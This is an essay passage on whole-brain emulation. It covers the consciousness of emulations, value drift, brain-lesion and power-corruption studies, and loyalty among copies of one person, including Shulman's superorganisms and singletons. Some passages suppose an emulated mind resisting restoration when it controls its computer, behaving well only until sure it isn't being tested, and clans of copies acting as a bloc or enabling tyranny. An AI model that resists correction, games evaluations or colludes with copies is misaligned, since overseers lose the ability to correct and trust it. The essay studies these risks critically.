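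Bostrom worries instead that emulations may start out conscious and lose their consciousness as they outsource their mental functions. This might be easier to notice, since the minds would change in structure and stop resembling people. It could also be harder to prevent, since each step would make somebody more competitive. Whether it happens depends on whether consciousness is useful. Brains evolved it, so it presumably either helps with something or accompanies something that does. Nobody knows whether a more efficient design could do the same work without it.

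Much of the case for welcoming the age of emulations depends on whether emulations would be conscious. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan says that being more interested in trillions of emulations than in the remaining humans makes sense only if the emulations are literally conscious. Hanson's ratings give a rough threshold. If a world of unfeeling emulations and no humans scores 0, a future in which emulations replace us beats a future without AI only if the chance that they feel is greater than 2/4.9, or about 41 per cent. A world without feeling might deserve more than 0, since a world of torment would be worse, and a higher score would lower the threshold.

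Baum sees the chance that emulations would feel nothing as a reason not to upload people at all. He is less sure about restricting the research that leads to uploading, because neuroscience and better imaging also help medicine.

In *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland*, Alexander offers what he calls a very faint glimmer of hope for a world with no conscious beings left. He imagines an economy of tiny, fast, mindless agents that behave as predictably as matter. Patterns might form in it, start to reproduce, and eventually evolve into thinking creatures who mistake the economy for the laws of physics. He warns that the essay falls into "total crackpottery", and it would be unwise to rely on this possibility.

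### What selection would need

Selection works only if copies keep the values that made their lineage successful, and even an exact copy can change after it is made. Hanson suggests that an emulation with a million identical siblings would try hard to be different from them, including in its values. Suppose the strivers double each generation, but 5 per cent of them then take up hobbies and no hobbyists become strivers. The strivers grow 1.9-fold, and the two groups settle at half the population each. If 10 per cent take up hobbies, the strivers' share shrinks towards zero. Employers could counter this by restarting workers from a file saved before they changed, so hobbies are most likely to survive where emulations control their own copying.

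Human desires may also be hard to remove, which should slow the change at first. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans, even when some no longer served a purpose. But a reader of Hanson's reply to Alexander argues that a firm needs to improve only one emulation. If a trimmed version did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power, its copies could take over an industry. The researchers who made it could charge 5 per cent of its wages, giving others a strong incentive to look for further cuts.

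The hobbyists could respond by putting off their pleasures while there was still room to grow. They would then double as fast as the strivers, and could go back to music and parties when growth ended. They would need the self-control to wait and some way to keep wanting music in the meantime. It might help to do as Bostrom suggests and give a trusted overseer, perhaps an earlier copy of oneself, the power to undo changes one wouldn't have approved of beforehand.

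The outcome also depends on who does the selecting. A comment on Hanson's 2025 essay quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who points out that most dogs have evolved to be friendly because people decide which dogs breed. By his definition, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. Emulations that humans owned and copied would be domesticated, and might well become gentler with each generation. But the owners would select for traits that suited them, so they might preserve an emulation's kindness to its owners but not its love of poetry. Hanson's emulations decide for themselves whether to accept an offer to be copied, so they would be closer to feral.

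Concern for others could also survive because it makes someone a more attractive partner. People prefer partners who won't cheat them, and people usually don't cheat those they care about. Bostrom's auditors might even strengthen this advantage, because a firm that could inspect a mind could tell real concern from faked concern. However, the firm would be checking for concern towards itself, so this wouldn't protect outsiders who have nothing to trade.

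## Whether a mind keeps its concern for others when it is damaged, edited or empowered

The case for emulation depends on a decent donor's concern for other people surviving both the copying and whatever happens to the copy afterwards. Critics doubt that it would survive one or both. Nobody has an emulation to observe, so both sides argue from evidence about living people. Neuropsychologists have studied patients who seem to have lost some of their concern after brain damage, and economists have run experiments on people who gained power over others' money or who differed in intelligence. There is hardly any evidence about how editing a mind or running it for centuries would affect its concern for others.

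### High intelligence with little guilt

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, helps produce social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. A burst aneurysm or tumour surgery can damage it while leaving most of the brain intact. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six patients with damage to both sides of this region. One patient had an IQ of 143, but a clinician who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated that patient as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

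Twelve healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain answered the same questions. The groups gave similar answers when a scenario had no moral content, or when the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The ventromedial patients were more likely to endorse direct harms on which healthy people disagreed, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. Their odds of endorsing such an act were 4.7 times those of healthy people, so if 30 per cent of healthy people would say yes, about 67 per cent of these patients would. But every patient refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it.

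The patients still knew the usual moral rules. Koenigs and colleagues think they lacked the emotional reaction that normally competes with the rule about saving more lives. Some philosophers would endorse the same acts on principle, so the patients' answers aren't evidence of cruelty. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and as *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out, nobody knows what the patients would do in a real one. Patients with this damage are also more likely than other people to reject an unfair offer of money, even though they lose money by refusing. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poor control of anger. An emulation with a similar fault might therefore anger easily as well as feel little guilt.

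Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, measured how much effort people would make for someone else. They tested 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. In each round, participants could rest and earn one credit or squeeze a handle hard and earn up to ten. The credits were converted to real money, which went to an anonymous stranger in half the rounds. The ventromedial patients earned about as much for themselves as the others did, but for the stranger they earned 27 per cent fewer credits than healthy people and 24 per cent fewer than the other patients.

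Losing about a quarter of one's helpfulness is serious, but it is far from not caring. Damage also didn't always reduce concern. Lockwood and colleagues found less helping after damage near the midline of the region, but relatively more after damage further to the side. Damage to the hippocampus, a area important for memory, seems to affect moral judgement in the opposite way from ventromedial damage. In McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, patients with hippocampal damage were less willing than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several. An engineer therefore couldn't assume that a faulty emulation would tend towards selfishness or any other particular failing.

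A patient might also be willing to care about others but bad at it. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, let participants overhear an actor describe a personal tragedy and then had them divide money. Comparison participants gave more to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, tested whether such patients avoid empathy when given a choice. Before seeing each photograph of a child refugee, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 ventromedial patients chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for healthy people.

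With so few patients, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, and choosing to think about a photograph takes very little effort. Still, the two kinds of failure would need different remedies. An emulation that wanted to help but misread people might welcome a program that alerted it when somebody was upset, while one that didn't want to know would turn the program off.

### Damage in childhood

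Similar damage seems to do more harm in early childhood. Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009), in *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, examined all seven patients in their registry whose prefrontal cortex was damaged by about age five, with little or no damage elsewhere. Five had IQs in the average range, but six had severe social impairments, and none of the three adults could live independently. Seven patients with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain didn't show the same pattern. The psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study, which makes the ratings less reliable. The one patient who got on fairly well had the worst ventromedial damage of the seven, so the damage visible on a scan doesn't reliably predict the outcome.

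Anderson and colleagues wanted to know how closely their patients resembled J.P., whose case other researchers had published in 1948. A surgeon found that J.P.'s right frontal lobe was missing or had shrunk to almost nothing. J.P. had roughly average intelligence and elaborate manners, especially with people in authority. But other children disliked him, and he later stole cars to go joyriding. A polite conversation with an examiner would have been a poor test of his character, and it might also be a poor test of an emulation's.

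An emulated adult would probably resemble the adult patients more, because it would start with everything the donor had learned about how to treat people. Adults with this damage are more often a danger to themselves than to others. The childhood cases are more relevant to an emulated infant, or to a brain-inspired AI that had to learn right and wrong while impaired.

J.P.'s history gives some support to the hope that an emulation fit for work would also have much of its donor's character. He couldn't keep a job for more than a few months, so his employers presumably noticed that something was wrong. But a test of reasoning would not have screened him out, and reliability over months would not matter much to someone employing Hanson's short-lived copies.

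### Errors of copying

Lesions are not a close match for emulation errors. A lesion destroys tissue in one place, while a mistaken rule for one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type. The 2026 memo's comparison with a long course of drugs is closer to this kind of error.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe several ways errors could enter an emulation. Software that traces neurons through a scan can miss some of their connections, and so erase or distort memories. A simulation whose time steps are too long can make neurons fire in sync when they shouldn't. Small chemical differences can also matter. For example, a common variant of a gene that affects dopamine is associated with better working memory. Nobody knows which details of the brain support concern for others, so nobody can say which of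 these errors would weaken it.

Including more detail in an emulation costs more. Linssen and Koene, who work for a foundation that promotes emulation, expect competing companies to offer different levels of detail at different prices. They warn that cheap emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. They propose using a large set of tests, including tests of social understanding and helpful behaviour, to choose which details to include. But a company that rents out emulated accountants might not pay for the social tests. A mind like that of Koenigs's patient with an IQ of 143 could still score well on memory and reasoning.

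Shulman suggests that the first useful emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had gradually altered to work better. A company that waited for a trustworthy version could lose an enormous advantage to a rival that didn't wait. On this view, the dangerous period runs from the first productive emulation to the first trustworthy one, and the longer it lasts, the more likely people are to put untrustworthy emulations to work.

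Engineers could produce a productive emulation sooner by using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole model worked. Some opponents of emulation research argue that every gap filled this way makes the result less human. Many mechanisms could fill a gap well enough to produce a competent mind, but few would work as the donor's brain did. The emulation might behave like the donor for half a minute and then slowly become someone else, as artificial learning rules changed the connections copied from the donor.

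Early tests might miss this. Suppose, as an invented example, that a faulty learning rule makes certain connections 0.1 per cent stronger each day than they would have been in the donor. After a week the error is 0.7 per cent, which might have no visible effect. If it compounds for a year, the connections end up 44 per cent too strong, since 1.001^365 is about 1.44. Living brains have ways of correcting such imbalances, and a good emulation would copy them. But these are among the slow processes that neuroscientists understand least, so engineers would be especially tempted to fill them in with guesses.

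The argument seems right about training that rewards useful work. Engineers could also train the missing parts to reproduce recordings of the donor's brain and behaviour, which should keep the result closer to the donor. But the recordings would cover only situations the donor had been in, so they wouldn't show how she would treat people who could no longer do anything for her.

### Value drift in a single mind

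A perfect copy would also change as it lived. Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind wants that its earlier self would not have chosen. Someone who slowly stops caring about his friends because he is always busy has drifted, even if he never notices or regrets it. A student who takes up philosophy to question her beliefs, and then gives some of them up, has not drifted, because she wanted that kind of change.

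Editing could cause this much faster than ordinary life does. Lockwood and colleagues' patients worked less for strangers, and they also responded differently from healthy people to the effort a task required. An engineer who wanted emulations to mind hard work less might therefore alter a part of the brain that also supports helping others. This is only a guess, because a careful adjustment is very different from a haemorrhage, but the brain systems that support hard work and concern for others are unlikely to be completely separate.

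The harm from a series of edits depends on whether their side effects tend to go the same way. Suppose each edit shifts an emulation's concern for others up or down at random by about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. Random shifts partly cancel out, so after 100 edits the typical total is √100 × 0.1, or one standard deviation. The emulation would be noticeably kinder or colder, but still well within the human range. If each edit also lowers concern by 0.05 standard deviations on average, after 100 edits the emulation would typically be about five standard deviations below where it started, which is colder than almost anyone alive. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would be hard to detect in one round of testing, so engineers would do better to compare each new version with the original person than with the previous version.

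Linssen and Koene expect a person's personality, needs and goals to shift after uploading, even if no one edits the mind, because the person no longer has a biological body. They don't say in which direction. Someone who no longer fears illness might become more generous, or less patient with people who still get sick.

Isolation could make drift worse. A very fast emulation with only living people to talk to would be alone for most of its waking life. Long solitary confinement often damages prisoners' mental health, but prisoners don't choose it and usually have little to do. An emulated mathematician with a library and an absorbing problem might be much happier than a prisoner in solitary. At five times human speed, the 2026 memo's estimate for early emulations, a one-minute wait for a reply would feel like five minutes, no worse than a slow exchange of text messages.

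Running several emulations together at the same speed would deal with loneliness, since people lived in small bands for most of human history. It would do less to prevent drift, because the members of a small group could all change in the same way and still seem normal to one another. Regular contact with outsiders might help, provided the group still cared what they thought.

### What a saved copy can undo

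Restarting an emulation from a saved file every year or so should undo ordinary drift, a bad edit or the effects of a cruel employer, but it doesn't fix faults already in the file. If the emulation has a wrong learning rule, each new copy will start to go wrong in the same way, and frequent restoration might only hide the problem from people who look for it in the first few weeks. Restarting also doesn't remove whatever caused the change, so an emulation that became arrogant after a year of absolute authority will probably become arrogant again if it is given the same authority for another year.

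The restored mind also has to read its predecessor's notes, or the project loses a year's work. But in reading them it may pick up the predecessor's attitudes along with the results, much as students pick up the prejudices of a teacher they admire.

Somebody must also decide when to restore an emulation to an earlier version. An emulation that has become indifferent to other people is unlikely to think it needs restoring, and may resist if it controls the computer. An outsider deciding for it has to judge whether its values have drifted or it has grown wiser. Suppose an emulated researcher concludes after 50 subjective years that her sponsors are behaving badly. They would be tempted to call this value drift and restore the version that agreed with them, even though she might be right.

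### People given power over other people's pay

Comparing bosses with their employees can't show whether power makes people selfish, because selfish people may be better at getting promoted. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning power themselves in two experiments for *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders had complete freedom to decide what they and their followers would earn. They could benefit the whole group, or take more for themselves in ways that left the group with less in total.

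In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to abuse their position if they had more followers or more ways to impose their will. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Honest people made fewer harmful decisions at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power".

This means that choosing an honest donor may not solve the problem. An honest donor would still be better than a dishonest one, but her honesty on the day of the scan might be a poor guide to how her emulation would behave after years in charge. This also suggests that it is worth setting separate limits on how many people an emulation controls and how many things it may do to them.

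Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and a lot of testosterone. An emulation's hormones would be numbers in a program, so an engineer could turn the testosterone down, but other evidence gives little reason to expect that this would make the emulation less selfish. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found that people with more testosterone in their hair shared about as much money with another player as everyone else did, and contributed about as much to a common fund. This doesn't refute the result about leaders, because nobody in those games had several followers to exploit, but it is a reason not to treat one hormone as the cause of selfishness.

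People who might lose power may behave differently from those who feel secure. According to *On power and its corrupting effects*, power-holders whose position is at risk show an unhealthy pattern of heart activity. If fear of losing power also makes people behave worse, an emulated ruler with many rivals could be more dangerous than one without, though a ruler without rivals would be harder to remove.

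The experiments may overstate the effect of power, because taking extra money from strangers in a laboratory does them little harm, and people who do it might be horrified at the idea of ruining someone. Or they may understate it, because the leaders could gain only small sums and had no flatterers, no enemies and no time to get used to being obeyed. A laboratory session is slight evidence about how a ruler would behave after living for more than two centuries. The experiments do make it harder to believe that decent people are unaffected by power, but they don't show that power eventually corrupts everyone.

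### Whether clever people are kinder or see further ahead

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player does better by cheating, whatever the other player does.

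Repeating the game changes this. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *d* of another one, and that your partner will cooperate until you cheat and then cheat in every later round. If you always cooperate, your expected total is 3/(1−*d*). If you always cheat, it is 5 + *d*/(1−*d*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. A completely selfish player who works this out will cooperate, so cooperation in a repeated game may come from foresight rather than kindness.

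In 2008, the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma games played at a range of American universities. Students cooperated about 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, so test scores may not be the reason. In 2019, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published a more direct test. They grouped people by intelligence and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. Their advantage was strong in games where cheating brought an immediate gain but a later loss. Agreeableness, a personality trait closer to kindness, raised cooperation only temporarily.

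The clever players seem mainly to have been better at seeing how cheating would hurt them later. This is reassuring if emulations need one another, because making selfish people more intelligent might stop some of them from ruining things for everyone, including themselves. It is much less reassuring for anyone the emulations don't need. If your partner can't punish you and has to go on cooperating, cheating earns you 5 in every round and cooperating earns you 3, so a player with perfect foresight and no concern for the partner would always cheat.

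Becoming more intelligent than everyone else could therefore have two opposite effects. It would help an emulation see why it should keep good relations with people who can retaliate, but also help it find ways to prevent retaliation. The experiments measured the first effect among people of roughly similar power and weren't designed to measure the second.

Intelligence could still help an emulation that already means well. *Intelligence and Moral Development* quotes the view that deciding which rules and policies would serve a shared purpose is "a difficult intellectual challenge". To test whether greater intelligence makes people kinder, a researcher would have to measure what they give in anonymous games with no further rounds. Even then, the differences among students who take the same tests may have little bearing on how a student differs from a mind far beyond any human.

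### What early emulations could show

Emulated animals could settle part of the question about copying. Rats would be more useful for this than roundworms, because living rats will sometimes free a trapped cage-mate even when they get nothing for it. If researchers recorded how often particular rats did this, scanned them, and found that the emulated rats did it about as often, that would be good evidence that at least a simple kind of concern can survive copying. They would need to repeat the test over many emulated months, because an error in the learning rules might not show up in the first week.

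Linssen and Koene want to check human emulations by comparing results from the same tests before and after copying. A good match counts as success even if the scores are low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before being an upload has had time to change the person, which would separate copying errors from later drift. They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

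Emulations would also allow an experiment on power that nobody can run on living people. Researchers could start two copies from the same file, give one authority over others, and treat them alike in every other way. Any lasting difference would be an effect of power on that particular person. If the authority existed only in a virtual world, no outsider would be at risk, although the emulated followers might be. However, a clever emulation might suspect a test and behave well until it was sure it wasn't being tested.

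Repeated trials could also put an upper limit on the rate of rare failures. If 3,000 copies each faced a temptation and none gave in, researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000 (the usual rule is to divide three by the number of trials). That limit would apply only to temptations like those in the test, so a copy that refused a bribe might still accept an offer to rule a country.

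Researchers might deliberately introduce errors into saved copies to find out which errors reduce concern for others. This would answer the question about fidelity much more directly than studies of patients, because the researchers would choose the damage and could compare each damaged copy with an intact one. It would also mean creating brain-damaged people on purpose, some of them perhaps in great distress, and researchers willing to do that may not be reliable judges of whether a copy's moral feelings are normal.

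Drift over a long life would take the longest to check. At a speed-up of 1,000, researchers could watch a century of subjective time in about five weeks. At a speed-up of five, it would take 20 years, and running one copy for just ten subjective years would cost about 700 million dollars at the 2026 memo's central estimate of 40,000 dollars an hour. A company in a race would probably put its emulations to work long before anyone had seen how one behaved at a subjective age of 150.

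## Whether copies of one person would be loyal to one another

An emulation that kept its donor's character would often live and work among copies with the same character. If the copies weren't loyal to one another, every clan of copies would contain rivals, and an emulation might cheat or delete its copies as readily as a selfish person cheats strangers. If they were loyal, the clan could act as a bloc against everyone else.

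Any member of an ordinary conspiracy can expose it. Suppose each of 100 officers planning a coup has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If the officers were instead 100 newly made copies of one person, their decisions would not be independent. If the first copy hears the plan and keeps quiet, the others probably will too. But their similarity is also a weakness, because an outsider who finds a bribe that works on the first copy can offer it to all the others.

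### What "my" means after copying

A copy starts with all her donor's wants, but the wants the donor had about herself are now about the copy. If a woman wants her daughter to be happy, all her copies want this for the same child, and they can share the work. But if she wants to go on living, each copy wants this for herself, and that want gives her no reason to care whether another copy survives.

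Possessions and relationships are hard to divide between copies. In Hanson's example of the copied lawyer, the copy starts without the original's job, spouse and belongings but remembers having all of them. She agreed to this beforehand, but agreeing may have been easier before she knew which of the two she would be.

A clan's loyalty depends partly on what its donor cared about. Copies of someone devoted to a cause would share that goal, while copies of someone who cared mainly about his own comfort would want the same things for themselves and compete for them. A thoroughly selfish donor might produce a clan that could hardly agree on anything, which would give outsiders some protection.

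### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much two copies would need to care about each other to cooperate. With the same payoffs as before, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 5 and her partner gets 0. Let *w* be the weight a copy gives to her twin's points relative to her own. At *w* = 0 she is entirely selfish, and at *w* = 1 she cares about both equally.

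If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and cheating is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above two-thirds. If the twin cheats, cooperating is worth 5*w* and cheating is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above a quarter. A copy whose *w* is above two-thirds therefore cooperates whatever her twin does, and a copy whose *w* is below a quarter always cheats.

A copy who is fond of her twin but still puts herself first behaves less predictably. At *w* = 1/2, she cooperates with a twin who cheats, because she loses 1 point and the twin gains 4, which she counts as 2. But she cheats a twin who cooperates, because she gains 2 points and the twin loses 3, which she counts as 1.5. Each copy would like the other to be the one who cooperates, so they could quarrel despite their affection.

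Being identical doesn't make copies care about each other. Two exact copies of a man who cares about nobody both start with a weight of zero, and both cheat. They might still cooperate if each reasons that an identical mind in the same position will choose as he does. Then they get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they cheat, so he prefers to cooperate. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the twin makes the same choice with probability *q*, a copy who reasons this way expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from cheating, so cooperating looks better if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

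Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and cheating earns more whatever the other copy does. Philosophers are similarly divided over Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a small sum. A very accurate predictor has put a larger sum in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 31 per cent favoured taking only the closed box, which means treating your choice as a sign of what the predictor has already done, and 39 per cent favoured taking both. Whether selfish copies cooperate might therefore depend on their donor's view of Newcomb's problem.

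The reasoning also requires both copies to face the same choice. If an original is deciding whether to delete a copy that has finished its work, she can't expect the copy to choose as she does, because the copy has no choice to make.

Unselfish copies could face a dilemma too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who rationally pursue any goals, not only selfish ones, may all achieve less than if they had not done so. For example, two copies raising money for different charities could waste money competing for the same donors.

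### Whether another copy's survival counts as one's own

A copy might also be loyal because she thinks of the others as continuing her own life. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that "Relation R" is what matters in survival, rather than strictly being the same person. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so an old man can be continuous with a boy whose life he barely remembers.

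Parfit's best-known example is a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy somewhere else. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that there is no relevant difference between this and ordinary survival. But it adds that the argument may also show we have little self-interested reason to care about surviving. If an emulation accepted that second conclusion, she might not mind being deleted, but she wouldn't necessarily be more attached to her clan than to anyone else.

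Two copies also share less as time passes. Deleting a copy after a short task loses only her memories of that task, which fits Hanson's expectation that emulations would see deletion as forgetting. But two copies who have lived apart for 20 years share only their life before they separated. Parfit's view is therefore a better reason to accept deletion after a short task than to be loyal to a copy one hasn't met for decades.

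Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives teletransportation. *Who Are You?* (Carroll, 2009) reports the results of the first PhilPapers survey, in which 36 per cent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival, 31 per cent favoured death, and 33 per cent gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, which included a wider range of philosophers, 35 per cent chose survival and 40 per cent chose death. Among departments comparable to those in the first survey, the figures were 36 and 34 per cent, so opinion had probably changed less than the overall figures suggest.

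The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Only 27 per cent thought the person would survive, and 54 per cent thought they would die. Some philosophers may have chosen death because they doubt that software could be conscious, since those who thought future AI systems might be conscious were more likely to choose survival. The teletransporter question is closer to the situation of an emulation considering another copy of itself on similar hardware. Emulations might also be more likely than philosophers to choose survival, because most people who thought uploading would kill them would have refused it.

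Both questions are about a person's successor. Shulman himself notes that the teletransporter question doesn't cover "copy-siblings", copies of the same person who exist at the same time. A woman could believe that she would survive teletransportation and still object strongly to a proposal to delete her and keep her copy-sibling.

### Evidence from twins

Identical twins are the closest living equivalent to copies, although they share genes and not memories. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma game. The identical twins cooperated more often and more consistently. This fits the theory that evolution favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes.

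But results from children are less encouraging. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, tested 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged seven to nine, on a task in which they pulled an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, the identical pairs competed less, as expected. When both twins were rewarded for every success, the identical pairs competed much more than the fraternal ones over who got which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest this was because neither twin was securely dominant. Copies could have the same problem, because they would start with equal ability and an equal claim to be in charge.

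A larger study, *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), observed 883 children aged six and a half while they worked for themselves or for their twin. It found no difference between identical and fraternal twins in how hard they worked for each other. The results suggested that children's effort for their twin depended partly on how the twin treated them.

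Adults say they feel closer to an identical twin than to a fraternal one, but the difference may be small. In *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017) asked twins from a Spanish registry how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 10, with statements such as "I am one with my twin". In the first of their three studies, with 190 participants, identical twins averaged 7.97 and fraternal twins 7.01. But the fraternal group included brother-and-sister pairs, who averaged 6.19. Fraternal twins of the same sex averaged 7.76, just 0.21 below the identical twins. This smaller gap is more relevant to copies, who would at least start out with the same sex.

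In the other two studies, Vázquez and colleagues found that identical twins were also more willing to forgive their twin and make sacrifices for them. But the twins reported their willingness to sacrifice on a questionnaire, without having to give anything up.

Growing up together can't fully explain these bonds. Human Bridges' *The Science of Twins and the Human Fascination With Them* reports that identical twins raised apart also form closer ties than fraternal twins. But twins also fight more. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships* reports that twins have more intense relationships than other siblings in several respects, including how much they support each other or fight.

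Twins may also coordinate well without special loyalty. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* tested whether pairs of children could reach agreement without discussing it. Identical twins did so more than fraternal twins or unrelated children of the same age growing up as siblings. Copies with identical memories should be even better at guessing each other's answers. This would help them cooperate, but a copy who wanted to cheat another could use the same knowledge to predict the other's actions.

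There is little evidence about whether closeness between twins makes them treat outsiders worse. *Cooperative and competitive attitudes*, a study of infant twins, cites a 2005 finding by DiLalla that five-year-old twins were less helpful than other children when playing with same-sex peers, though no more aggressive. This behavior is much milder than plotting against the rest of humanity.

Twin studies show that being very similar doesn't reliably make people cooperate, even when they have the same parents and have known each other all their lives. These studies could understate loyalty between copies, who would share all their memories up to the moment of copying, or overstate it, because copies, unlike twins, would have competing claims to the same spouse and money.

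### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman argues in his 2010 paper that competition would favour loyal clans, which he calls superorganisms, even if loyalty were uncommon at first. Members of a clan could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might share Parfit's view of personal identity. Others might see deletion as death but care more about a cause than about their lives. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies remained to take up her projects.

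Such a group could get the extra output of short-lived copies without having to persuade reluctant workers to accept deletion. Shulman thinks the gains from better training could be even larger. The group could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best performers as the starting point for the next generation, and delete the rest. If each round raised output by 2 per cent, 50 rounds would raise it about 2.7-fold. Some training methods would work only on that mind, so rival clans wouldn't benefit from borrowing them.

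The group could make its members' motives reliable in much the same way. It would test a saved version in staged situations, examine its software for signs of disloyalty, and copy only a version that passed. Each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change its values much. Shulman concludes that the group could have any number of members with the same stable motives, and that they could work together even without laws forcing them to.

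Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. Suppose Anna is about to be copied into Beth and Clara, and cares equally about both. Suppose also that the copies will play a prisoner's dilemma in which they get a total of 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one cheats, and 2 if both cheat. Anna wants them to cooperate, but a selfish Beth, once she exists, would rather cheat Clara. So before she is copied, Anna would benefit from becoming someone whose copies will care about each other. People today have no such reason to change how they feel about their twins.

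Shulman then argues that the market would spread these groups. If wages have fallen to what an emulation costs to run, a small advantage is enough to displace competitors. In the earlier invented example, a lawyer needs 5 an hour. A superorganism whose lawyers did 10 per cent more work each hour could charge about 4.55 for the equivalent of an ordinary lawyer's hour of work. The ordinary lawyer couldn't match this and still pay for her hardware.

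Superorganisms would also have an easier way to pay for research. A company that had paid to improve a worker could profit only by limiting how many copies of her were made. It could use copyright law, but pirates would have a huge incentive to steal a file that could do most of the work in the economy. Shulman argues that members of a superorganism would voluntarily limit their numbers, since all of them would want the profits to go towards the group's aims.

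If only one country banned superorganisms, faster-growing neighbours could overtake it, as they could a country that imposed Bostrom's tax alone. Shulman adds that a country dominated by superorganisms might be much more willing to go to war.

He imagines two powers, each with weapons that could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack. Before dying, the victim could strike back and kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That threat should deter a country of people who care about their own lives, since each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. But a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies on hardware built from the spoils of war. If its population doubled every month, it would return to full size in a little over three months. He argues that its members would see the losses as no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement they already accept.

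The example shows how willingness to die could weaken deterrence, but it probably exaggerates the contrast. An emulation who cared a great deal about surviving might also feel safe if she had a backup outside the target area. And a superorganism that didn't mind losing members could still mind losing factories or the war. Before attacking, its leaders would have to believe, perhaps wrongly, that enough hardware would survive the retaliation for it to recover.

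### Easier tyranny and easier treaties

Shulman thinks superorganisms would make it easier for a singleton to form. Copies made from one tested file could staff a whole army, police force and bureaucracy, and could be restarted regularly to keep them loyal. There could be one police officer for every other resident. A government with such a force could keep people from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a democratic constitution. It could also create a totalitarian state that mutiny would never end.

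The same loyal copies could help rivals reach agreements that would otherwise fail for lack of trust. Two countries that want to restrict a dangerous technology each fear that the other will cheat and that the other's inspectors will spy. Shulman suggests joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. The teams would run inside a program whose code everyone could read. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and messages to the outside would be public and too short to contain hidden codes. The countries would regularly restore the inspectors to their saved state, erasing what they had learned about a country so that nobody could use it to attack that country.

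Such agreements could grow into a singleton with many partners by bringing in more groups. Shulman thinks emulations who could form one would probably try, to escape uncontrolled competition. This singleton would be more like a treaty organisation than a conquest, though everyone outside the ruling coalition would still have to live under it.

Copies also seem more naturally suited to working as inspectors than as soldiers, because each country needs to trust only its own inspector. A country that had tested her thoroughly would have good reason to believe her reports. It would still have to check that the other side hadn't tampered with the shared program, and it would be hard to be sure.

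### Hanson's reply

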